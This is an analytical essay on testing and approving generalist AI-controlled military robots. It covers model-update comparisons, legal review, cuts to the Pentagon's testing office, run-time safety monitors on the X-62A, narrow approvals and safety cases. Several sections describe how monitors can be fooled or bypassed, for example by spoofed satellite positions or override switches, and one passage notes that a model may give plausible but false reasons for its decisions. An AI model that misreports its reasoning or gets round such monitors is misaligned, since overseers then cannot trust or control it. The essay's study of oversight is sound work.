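The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to whether the change is substantial, because a small change can alter behaviour a great deal. A better test would be to run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recorded scenes. If they make the same decision every time, testers can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than about 0.1% of similar scenes, provided the scenes are independent. If they differ in 12 scenes and the new version would shoot a civilian in five of them, the change is clearly substantial.

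Testers should also compare each update with the version that officials approved, not only with last month's. If every monthly update changed 0.5% of the robot's decisions, 36 updates could change up to 18% of them, though no single update looked important. This matters for the Coons and Reed bill, under which an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". The bill compares variants with a system that officials have verified, so on a strict reading the approval would not cover a long chain of variants that each resemble only the one before.

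The clause on new reviews covers "modified versions" of a weapon, but a new order can change how the robot is used without changing its software. If the army plans to move the robot from a road by day to a bridge by night, it is changing the intended mission and environment and should submit the robot for review again. But nobody plans the new use in advance when a corporal tells the robot to cover the door of a house. The commander must still respect the approval, but no official reviews the new use before the robot acts.

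Neither case has a public precedent, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews. NSPM-11's rule on suppliers' modifications may at least help officials learn of updates, but a change that is material under that rule is not necessarily substantial under the Directive.

### What the lawyers would need to know

Military lawyers would have little trouble with the machine gun, which is an ordinary weapon. They would find it harder to decide whether troops can direct it at military targets when a model chooses the targets and aims.

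The lawyers would need to know where the army intends to use the robot and how many civilians go there, as well as its error rate. A robot that mistakes one unarmed passer-by in 1,000 for an armed enemy would make that mistake about once every four years on a forest track with five passers-by a week. On a market road with 500 a day, it would do so once every two days.

They would also need test results for people whom the law of war protects even when weapons are nearby, such as a wounded soldier or one surrendering with a rifle still on his back. And they would need to know how the robot responds to an unlawful order, such as one to shoot everyone who leaves a house. The soldier firing an ordinary machine gun can refuse such an order, but a robot may have no one in that position.

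The services must conduct a legal review of any intended "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the clause doesn't limit this to substantial modifications. Read literally, it requires a monthly legal review for a robot that is retrained monthly. The lawyers could do this quickly if testers gave them a list of the scenes in which the robot's decisions had changed. Coons and Reed would let the under secretary for research respond to a conflict by waiving the updated legal review before fielding, even for more than a year. The robot would probably meet its most unfamiliar situations during such a conflict.

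### Is the Directive flexible or too permissive?

Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon drafted the 2023 version to be adaptable to new technologies. On this view, it matters little that the state matrix fits awkwardly, because reviewers approve a use, not a model. They can examine the error rate on the road, check the sector limits and reject every other use. General wording may also last longer than detailed rules for neural networks. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, expects innovation to make any policy on this technology outdated within about six months.

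Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having procedures but calls the Directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. That objection goes well beyond testing. A narrower worry for a generalist robot is that officials can approve a vague application without breaking a rule, because they decide what is "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable". The army could apply to use the robot for "perimeter security", offer 200 clean runs on one road as evidence, and be approved.

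Horowitz's view is convincing if something outside the model restricts the robot to the approved job, because approving a use then limits what the robot does. If only the manual forbids other jobs, officials have in practice accepted whatever the robot will do when someone asks, and the evidence from the road covers only a small part of that. The Directive lets officials insist on a physical or software barrier between uses but doesn't clearly require one. Its closest rule requires engagements to stay within constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions", which wouldn't rule out a new kind of order, because the commander who gives it intends the new use.

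## What do autonomy-testing researchers criticise, and what do defenders of the system reply?

The main complaints from researchers who study autonomy testing are that nobody can fully specify a good decision, that testing stops while systems are still changing, that suppliers keep their models closed, and that the Pentagon's testing offices lack staff, test ranges and independence. Defenders reply that the existing rules already address much of this, that officers have their own reasons to refuse unreliable weapons, and that waiting for better tests also leads to deaths. The complaint about the testing offices is the best documented. Most of the technical complaints predate generalist robots, but these robots make most of them more serious.

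Many of the technical arguments come from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divided a machine's decisions into perceiving what is there, reasoning about it and selecting an action. They accepted that ordinary tests work well for some autonomous systems, such as anti-lock brakes, which pump when a simple sensor reading crosses a threshold. Testing becomes much harder when a machine combines many inputs, builds its own picture of the world and works out possible actions instead of choosing from a list, as the resupply robot does.

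In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (2019), another IDA team, Wojton, Porter and colleagues, described the basic challenge as developing trust in a system's decisions across every situation it might encounter. For a robot that takes any order, those situations depend on what soldiers think to ask it to do.

### Writing down a good decision

Testers can easily check whether a robot meets a requirement to carry 80 kilograms up a 20-degree slope, but a requirement to "choose a sensible route" is much harder to test. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists ten recurring challenges for testers. One is that specifications for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because they rely on an analogy with human behaviour. For example, a specification that tells the robot to drive "as a careful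 soldier would" leaves out everything a careful soldier knows without being told.

Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers must now check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. For example, the requirements for a truck didn't need to include a rule against parking on a tent with people asleep in it, because the driver knew not to. Testers can check only for the failures they think of.

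Good results do not prove good decisions either. Suppose the resupply robot comes to a fork, goes left and arrives safely. It may have noticed that the right-hand track was flooded, or it may turn left more often because most of its training recordings show left turns. A tester who records only whether the supplies arrived would count both cases as successes. Sparrow and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to verify a complex system's decisions from mission results alone. They want instruments that record what happens inside the machine, so engineers can tell whether it misperceived the track or reasoned badly about it.

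The researchers cite road accidents. In two separate crashes, a Tesla on its semi-autonomous "auto-pilot" setting ran into the back of a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. A test vehicle developed by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. In each case investigators had to find out whether hardware had failed, the software had a defect, or the car had done what its designers intended. The cause matters because a new sensor will not correct a bad design choice.

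Defenders can reply that officials do not need a complete definition of a good decision, because they can specify what a machine must never do. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Engineers can sometimes use formal methods to prove such a property mathematically, without running the weapon thousands of times. But these methods work only on fairly small systems, they cannot prove every property an army might want, and any change to the software can invalidate the proof. They are therefore more useful for the code that controls the trigger than for the large model that aims the gun.

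The armed forces already approve some systems whose safety they cannot demonstrate by testing. Sparrow and colleagues cite systems containing explosives and similar materials, which the services deploy after analysts estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. No affordable test could confirm such a figure, so officials rely on an argument built from all the available evidence. This is a good precedent, but engineers understand how a fuze can fail much better than they understand how a large neural network can.

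The criticism is stronger for generalist robots. An army can add a requirement each time a single-purpose truck makes a bad decision, and the gaps in the requirements should gradually shrink. But it can also give a generalist robot new kinds of orders, each with its own standard for a good decision. The requirements for carrying water do not help a tester judge how the robot should hold a tarpaulin over a casualty.

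### Systems that change after the test

Traditional testers assess how well a system works today. Haugh and colleagues argued in 2018 that when software adapts its own behaviour during operations, testers must also predict how well it will work after it has changed.

That worry may be smaller for the resupply robot. If its developer fixes the weights before delivery, the robot's trips will not change the model. But the developer can send new weights every month, and a platoon may be able to teach the robot tasks itself, as Foundation says owners can with its latest humanoid. Testers therefore have less reason to worry about slow drift between updates and more about large changes when an update arrives.

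The way soldiers use the machine can change as well. Designers traditionally finish a system before working out its detailed tactics and training. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for an autonomous machine, the plan for dividing work between people and machine is part of the design, so developers need to experiment with real operators early. That plan is difficult to finish for a generalist robot, because a platoon can change the division of work without any change to the software, for example by starting to use the robot as a lookout.

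The defenders' best reply is that the rules also apply after fielding. Even Sparrow and colleagues observe that the Directive requires some activities before a programme formally starts and others after troops receive the weapon. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) goes further. It plans to collect evidence throughout a system's life, from the contractor's own tests to use by troops, and to work with industry on diagnostics built into the software. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, similarly called for a "technically grounded and dynamic framework" for AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces. On paper, then, the critics have largely won the argument that evaluation should continue after fielding.

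In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely omitted good practices such as involving testers early, and it made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon had addressed none of them by August, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee.

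In fiscal year 2025, the testing office, DOT&E, published 28 evaluations of individual systems. In ten of them it could not fully assess performance because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. It also judged the quality of testing in 26 cases and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which it describes as comparable to the previous nine years. One cause was that the systems tested did not represent those that troops would receive. A model update between testing and delivery could easily create the same mismatch for the resupply robot.

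### Closed models

Testers who want to know why a learned system fails need to examine its training data. Haugh and colleagues quote a saying among computer scientists that "the intelligence is in the data, not the algorithm." For supervised learning, they want someone to check that the data represent what the machine will meet in operations and have complete and correct labels. If every stretcher in the training data is pictured lying flat, a tester with access to the data can predict trouble with one leaning against a wall, a fault that testers without access would find only by chance.

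Autonomy-testing researchers also want access to the model's internal states. Engineers could use measurements of these states to diagnose faults, predict behaviour and find the limits of safe use, and soldiers could use good explanations to decide when to trust the machine. But even with full access, testers would have a lot of work to do to interpret the model. A tester can print every weight in one layer of a network and still be far from learning that it recognises cats by their ears and colouring.

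With commercial foundation models, the supplier may also refuse access. A robot company that builds on somebody else's model may not have the training data to hand over. The problem is therefore larger than for a narrow system that an army trained on its own recordings. Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz discuss this dependence in separate essays on NSPM-11 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

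Nguyen thinks the government can still obtain what it needs through contracts because it is a large customer, can buy from several rival suppliers, and can terminate a contract if a company breaks the terms. NSPM-11 also moves testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body. But Nguyen warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and the government still has to build much of its capacity for verification.

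Contracts are a reasonable answer if officials ask for the right terms. If a contract bans unapproved changes, testers know which version they have, but not what data the model learned from. The government's bargaining power probably also varies. A start-up that depends on Army contracts has good reason to share its records, while a large AI company with millions of civilian customers can refuse. In the other essay, Michael Horowitz questions how the country benefits if the dispute with Anthropic deprives it of a leading company's talent and technology.

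One might also object that armies trust drivers on the evidence of their driving, without looking inside their heads, and could judge robots the same way. Part of the answer is that drivers differ from one another. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment. Fog that causes one driver to misread a track and end up in a ditch could stop a thousand robots if they all run the same weights, so an army has more reason to look for a robot's faults beforehand.

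One advantage of generalist models here is that they can describe their decisions in ordinary language. A robot might report that it turned left because the other track was flooded. Haugh and colleagues consider self-reporting promising but note that testers would have to verify the reports too. A model that has learned to produce plausible reasons might mention the flood even if it played no part in the choice.

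### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created DOT&E's office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. Earlier scandals included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the service that wants to buy the weapon.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Hegseth estimated savings of $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*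 (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and the order reduced that number to 30. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a smaller cut, of about half, because it compared 94 existing employees with a future staff of 30 civilians and 15 service members.

The office has since recovered a little. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026. The land warfare unit, where an infantry robot would most naturally belong, fell from 19 positions to four and then rose to five. The Pentagon also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although new cyber and space units grew faster than most of the rest.

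The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know well. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though not entirely because of the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. More worrying for new robots, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, a faster way of buying prototypes and new equipment. Staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational testing. The Directive's testing rules apply to an autonomous weapon however the Pentagon buys it, but they provide less protection if nobody outside the service checks the tests.

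Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that IDA, which produced much of the research on testing autonomy, received notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Test ranges are a separate and older problem. DOT&E lists uncrewed systems among the areas where the Pentagon must close gaps in its ability to test. Safety rules, cost and limited airspace restrict live trials. When the office approves a test plan with conditions, a common reason is that the plan does not adequately cover places such as the Arctic or the tropics. To test whether a robot recognises a water can under snow, an army needs a snowy range and permission to run the robot there. The office also wants to recruit and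 train more specialists in AI and software.

The best defence of the cuts came from a former senior defence official, who told Defense One that a smaller DOT&E is unlikely to make equipment less safe. The services run the tests and write the first evaluations, and DOT&E provides a second opinion. The official considered lower testing standards a more serious danger but saw no sign of them in the order. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, and Military Times notes that GAO's auditors found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

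This defence is stronger for a familiar truck than for a generalist robot. Service testers have decades of experience with trucks and may rarely need a second opinion. With a new kind of machine they are more likely to overlook something, and their own service wants to buy it. The lack of a confirmed case so soon after the cuts is weak reassurance, because hidden faults take time to appear and fewer people are looking for them.

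Congress has tried to limit the damage without reversing the reorganisation. The defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to provide resources for outside research support and to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Lawmakers also demanded a report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

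The House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212, according to the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The bill contains a section on the office's deputy directors, whose posts were roughly equivalent to a two-star general's until the reorganisation removed their senior rank. A House Armed Services Committee draft would create a central list of test facilities and allow regional test centres, which might ease the shortage of ranges.

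By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports, one of outside researchers' main sources, from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since a report that a robot fails in snow would be useful to an enemy. But many of the reports had been public for years, so removing them does little to keep them from a foreign government. POGO also points out that the law requires an unclassified annual report and requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

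### One command to buy drones and fight with them

In July 2026 Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee the Pentagon's uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a larger change, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a team called Project Agincourt is preparing. He plans to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can improve equipment together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

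Under the team's November memo, which Vincent describes, the Pentagon is to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers where needed if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

This arrangement could answer some of the critics. Sparrow and colleagues wanted real operators to take part in experiments during development, and a command that connects soldiers directly with engineers could make that routine. An engineer might hear that a robot keeps dropping fuel cans the same week it happens. However, a command that chooses a robot, pays for it and depends on it in battle may also be reluctant to report that the robot does not work. Congress created an independent testing office to counter that reluctance, but the office is short of staff while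 the new command is being set up.

### Would commanders refuse an unreliable robot?

Horowitz and others think the basic framework is sound. In his essay on Trump's memorandum, Horowitz finds more continuity than change and agrees that commanders must remain accountable for how they use AI. Earlier supporters made a more practical case. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Paul Scharre of CNAS says the 2023 Directive made the senior reviews workable.

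Critics in the same article doubted that the process would restrain much. Mary Wareham, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, argued that the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. On that reading, a robot dog carrying supplies could get an autonomous cannon without senior approval. It could then fight a tank formation it met, even though tanks usually have people inside, as long as it did not target people.

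Horowitz trusts the armed forces to reject unreliable weapons, but that trust is harder to extend to purchasing, because the people who buy a weapon often don't fight with it. After Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress made DOT&E responsible in 1986 for live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see how well it protects its crew.

Programmes also often bring weak systems to operational testing. In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E rated four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The fall could easily be chance, since a group of 11 would do that badly about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed. But even at the older rate, nearly half the systems fell short in some way. A defender could fairly reply that the testers found these shortcomings.

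A commander can reject an unreliable robot only if she knows it is unreliable, and she depends on the testers to learn about rare failures. Her own experience may even mislead her, since she might trust the robot with a casualty after a long run of successful water deliveries. *T&E of AI and Autonomy* quotes an IDA argument that developers cannot build trust into such systems through design and testing alone, because each important kind of trust needs further deliberate work. For a generalist robot, that work would include teaching soldiers which of its successes they can generalise from.

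Horowitz writes that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to respect them. He therefore wants Congress to keep watching how the Pentagon uses AI.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth accepts that faster buying brings more risk. He said in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, an imperfect robot that arrives this year can save soldiers who would otherwise die before a better one arrives.

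The argument can be right. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that two soldiers a month die carrying supplies by hand, and that the robot would prevent both deaths. Six soldiers would then die during a three-month test. The robot may also have a hidden fault that the test would certainly find, and that would otherwise kill 30 people before anyone corrected it. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, the test would prevent three deaths on average, so the army should field the robot at once. If the chance is above 20%, the test would prevent more deaths than the delay causes. At 50%, for example, it would prevent 15.

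Officials can estimate that chance for a truck from the record of earlier trucks, but they have no such record for a generalist robot. Because every copy of the robot shares the same model, a single fault could kill far more than 30 people. Most of the people who die because of a delay are soldiers, while an armed robot's mistakes may kill civilians who had no say in the decision.

Testing does not always have to delay fielding. DOT&E wants testers to join programmes early, when faults are much cheaper and easier to fix, and Nguyen likewise treats both speed and safeguards as requirements. But early involvement takes staff, and five civilian positions for all land warfare will not be enough to cover many robot programmes.

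## Can run-time limits, narrower approvals or continuous testing close the gap?

Run-time limits, narrower approvals and continuous testing can close part of the gap. A simple program can keep a generalist robot inside a boundary or below a set speed whatever its model does. Officials can approve a few jobs at a time on good evidence, and continuous testing can reveal whether an update has made the robot less reliable at those jobs. But none of these can establish that the model will carry out an untested order sensibly, or that it can tell a combatant from a farmer in a place where nobody has tested it.

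### A simple program that can overrule the model

Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller with a simpler safeguard, which engineers check separately. A monitor measures what the machine is doing, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a backup controller then takes over with a well-understood manoeuvre, such as braking.

Some F-16 fighters have carried such a safeguard since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. The safeguard predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed the positions of the jet and the ground, but not the reason the pilot had stopped flying.

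The switching rule is the hard part. A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The backup has to take over while it can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of situations from which the backup can always recover the "recovery region", and the switch happens at its edge. Suppose the resupply robot is driving towards a boundary at speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it by *a* metres per second every second. The monitor must keep the remaining distance *d* large enough to stop in:

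d ≥ v² / 2a

In an invented example, the robot is moving at 3 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, so it has to start braking 3 metres before the boundary. On wet clay the same brakes might slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, and it would need 9 metres to stop. If the monitor were set for dry ground, the robot would slide 6 metres past the boundary.

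Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold when the real machine differs significantly from its mathematical model. Engineers could assume wet clay everywhere, but then the robot would brake 6 metres too early on every dry day. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current designs. Switching conditions set in advance are easy to check, but they depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics and can be over-cautious.

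The safeguard's main advantage for a robot that gets a new model every month is that engineers do not have to verify it again when the main controller changes. The safeguard depends on the brakes, the sensors and the weight of the vehicle, which stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues still do not regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. If a robot heads for the boundary fifty times a day, the safeguard can stop it safely each time, but the robot will not deliver its water.

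### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-known military tests of this approach used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental flight software. According to The Air Current, a safety system first proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human pilot. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) adds that the normal flight controls are completely independent of the experimental system, and that a specially trained pilot in the back seat can return to them at any time.

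AI agents made 12 test flights in the X-62A in December 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents DARPA's programme trained for dogfighting had taught themselves in billions of simulated runs. They had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, such as limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Developers added these rules before the live flights.

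In September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won.

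The programme made 21 test flights. Even if no pilot had needed to intervene, that would rule out only an intervention rate above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The flights are much better evidence that a good safeguard lets testers try unproven software on a real aircraft. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

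That safety record depended partly on the people in the cockpit, because a safety trip hands control of the jet to a pilot. The resupply robot has nobody aboard, but unlike a jet, it can stop. Stopping is a good backup on a forest track, but a poor one if the robot is carrying a stretcher and mortar rounds are landing nearby.

A newer safeguard, called Guardrails, intervenes gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

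command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the region from which the jet can still recover, λ is 1 and the backup flies a level 180-degree turn. In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits in many of them. In the altitude test the jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and in other tests it stayed out of forbidden airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate, so an official relying on that figure would need to ask how large a violation counted as success.

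A person was flying in these tests, so they provide no evidence about how well an AI flies. They are still relevant to AI because the safeguard is supposed to work regardless of who or what gives the commands, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test of that. Researchers have also combined run-time assurance with learned controllers. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used it to enforce position and speed limits on small drones (*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024). *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which run-time assurance supervised a neural network flying the X-62A.

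Some gaps in the evidence are closing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested conditions and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the X-62A's agents steered by live infrared data, and *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The school also tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within its user's limits, according to Aerospace Testing International. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, again with a pilot aboard who could retake control with a switch. James Valpiani, who ran that programme, said "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI would perform well and deserve trust in war.

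All these agents had narrow, well-defined jobs. Valpiani had earlier explained in *AI and test pilot duke it out in aerial dogfight* that dogfighting was chosen partly because testers know what success and failure look like. An instruction such as "help the medic" has no equally clear definition of success.

### What a monitor can check

The altitude floor in the Guardrails tests comes down to one subtraction:

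h = altitude − minimum altitude

The limit holds as long as *h* is not negative. Engineers can write similar formulas for the robot's position and speed, the force in its arms, the direction of its gun and the time since an officer authorised it to fire. They can also prove that the gun cannot fire while its trigger lock is closed.

Nobody can write such a formula for "this person is a combatant". Engineers could train a second neural network to recognise combatants and veto the first, which might prevent some mistakes. But they would then have to verify the second network, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. According to *Certified Control*, a monitor is a basis for trust only if its check is enough to ensure safety.

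A cruder check can sometimes replace the judgment. For example, a heat sensor could block the gun whenever a second warm body is within 20 metres of the target. That would protect a crowd in a market without identifying anyone in it. But it would also stop the robot from firing at two enemy soldiers walking together, and it would not protect a farmer walking alone.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If an enemy slowly alters the satellite signals until the robot's measured position is off by 200 metres, the robot will obey a boundary in the wrong place. A second measurement that does not use satellites, such as a count of wheel rotations, can catch large errors like this.

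Within those limits, run-time assurance, unlike ordinary testing, works even for orders nobody anticipated. If a sergeant tells the robot to chase a man into a village, the model may well direct it there, but the robot will stop at the boundary. The sergeant may sometimes have a good reason to remove the boundary, such as a wounded soldier lying ten metres beyond it. Hobbs and colleagues discuss whether people should be able to turn a safeguard off. If the army provides an override, the robot is no longer guaranteed to stop at the boundary once somebody uses it.

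### Approving one job at a time

Officials can also narrow the approval so that testing has less to prove. They could approve version 4.2 of the robot to carry water and batteries along one marked track, by day, until the end of March, rather than approve the robot for logistics in general. Testers could then run their trials on that track, and the expiry date would force a new review of the evidence.

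Flight testers already restrict neural networks to narrow conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The plan allowed only those two aircraft, within a fixed range of altitudes and with no adversary. Humans would fly to and from the test range, and the team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand.

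This gives officials a sound approval, but only for a small share of what the robot can attempt. Suppose the army wants 20 jobs in ten places, by day and night, in dry and wet weather. That makes 800 combinations. If each needs 299 clean ten-minute trials, or about 50 hours, testing them all takes about 40,000 hours. In 2,000 hours, testers could cover 40 combinations, or 5%. They could save time by showing that some places are alike, but the experiments with robot arms give little reason to assume that success at one job carries over to another.

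The approval also needs enforcing. The simplest way is to have soldiers choose from a menu of 40 approved jobs instead of giving spoken orders. If they want to speak, a language model could match each order to an item on the menu, and the robot could read the item back before moving. This prevents the robot from accepting "hold this tarpaulin" as a new job, but it could still do an approved job badly, or do something else while it is supposed to be fetching water.

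To the platoon, a robot limited to a fixed menu of approved jobs would be like a conventional robot. The model could still cope with variety within a job, such as a can of an unfamiliar shape, to the extent that testers had checked this. Engineers could also develop new jobs much faster if they only had to show the robot some examples instead of writing new software. Testing would take as long as before, however, so the generality would mostly benefit developers, and soldiers would still have to wait for each new job.

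### Could a robot earn a licence?

Armies train a recruit, watch him do simple tasks, and give him more responsibility as he gains experience, without testing him on every order he might receive. Civil authorities let people drive almost anywhere after a short test. On this analogy, the resupply robot could start by moving boxes in a depot, then travel along tracks with a soldier walking beside it, and work alone after several hundred successful trips.

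The X-62A programme advanced in steps of this kind. Its agents flew in simulation until they were routinely safe, then flew the real jet, starting with basic tests and moving on to defensive and then offensive manoeuvres. This approach makes sense for any new machine because early failures happen where they do the least harm.

The idea of a licence is harder to apply to robots. A driving examiner can learn a lot in under an hour because she already knows a great deal about people. She can assume that anyone who can steer through traffic can also recognise a child in fancy dress, so she doesn't check. Gao and colleagues' trials showed that this inference fails for robot models, so three hundred good trips with water don't qualify a robot to move a casualty.

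Robots that run the same weights can also all share the same blind spot. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of some dangerous blind spot, independently of the others. About ten will have it, and they will cause scattered accidents. If 1,000 robots instead run the same weights, and those weights have a 1% chance of containing the blind spot, there is a 99% chance that no robot has it and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number affected is ten in both cases, but an enemy who finds the blind spot in the shared weights can stop the whole fleet.

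For the same reason, the army can't get much protection by having one robot check another. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of hazards would both miss the same hazard only once in 10,000. Two copies of one model may miss the same hazards, in which case the second adds nothing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It suggests using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, so that a radar might catch what a camera missed.

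Robots running copies of one model do have an advantage in gathering evidence. If 100 robots each make ten deliveries a day, the army gets evidence about the model from 1,000 deliveries daily, while a human driver's experience is evidence only about that driver. But the robots' evidence stops applying when the developer retrains the model, whereas a driver who takes a first-aid course doesn't have to pass the driving test again. A robot's licence would have to cover one version of the model and one class of work, and lapse with every update until testers had checked the new version, which would make it a form of narrow approval.

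### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its authors start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. For the robot's water deliveries, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to carry water along the marked track by day until the end of March. The smaller claims and their evidence could be:

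- The robot will not hit anyone hard enough to injure them. Evidence: a monitor holds it to walking pace, and testers measured the force of a collision at that speed.
- It will not leave the track. Evidence: tests of the boundary monitor on dry and wet ground, and with jammed satellite signals.
- It will deliver the cans on at least 99% of trips. Evidence: 299 clean trials, with an account of why the trials resemble real trips.
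- The robot on the track is the one that testers examined. Evidence: a program that refuses to start if the weights have changed.

The argument also has to include a reason why these four claims are enough to establish the main one. A reviewer might object that nobody has considered what happens when a soldier sits on the robot, or when its battery catches fire. The main benefit of the method is that it puts assumptions in writing, where critics can attack them more easily than if they stayed in an engineer's head. The method can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about the trigger lock and a statistical estimate of delivery failures.

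The method adds no certainty to the claims it combines. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. With 20 claims at 95% each, it could be zero.

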